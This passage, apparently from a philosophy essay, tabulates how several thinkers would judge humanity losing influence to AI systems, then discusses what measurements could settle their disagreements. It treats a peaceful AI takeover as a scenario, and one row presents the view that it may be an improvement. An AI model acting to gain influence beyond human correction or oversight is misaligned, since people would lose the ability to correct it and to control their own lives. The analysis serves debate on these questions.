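| Argument from correction | A serious risk, because people could not put things right if the system failed | Whether anything else reliably corrects its mistakes |
| Pettit | A wrong, if something can now interfere unchecked in people's basic liberties | Which agent has that power, and whether courts or anyone else can stop it |
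| Sen | A loss of agency, which better health does not cancel | Whether the system would act differently if people valued different things |
| Kolodny | A wrong, if some people now have more influence than others | How the remaining influence is divided |
| Barnett | Possibly an improvement | Whether AI systems have interests, and whether people's rights will last |
| Nyholm | Nothing, until we know what the influence was over | Whether people lost control of their own lives or of somebody else's |

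Researchers could answer several of the questions in the last column if, while measuring the loss, they also recorded who gained influence, whose lives it affected and whether courts could still overrule an AI system. Measures of human influence can't establish whether AI systems have interests.

The views would agree much more if people had become sicker and poorer. Barnett would no longer count the change as peaceful, and those who care only about outcomes would have a reason to regret it. They would still have to show that the loss of influence caused the harm, since people who keep their influence can also make themselves sicker and poorer.
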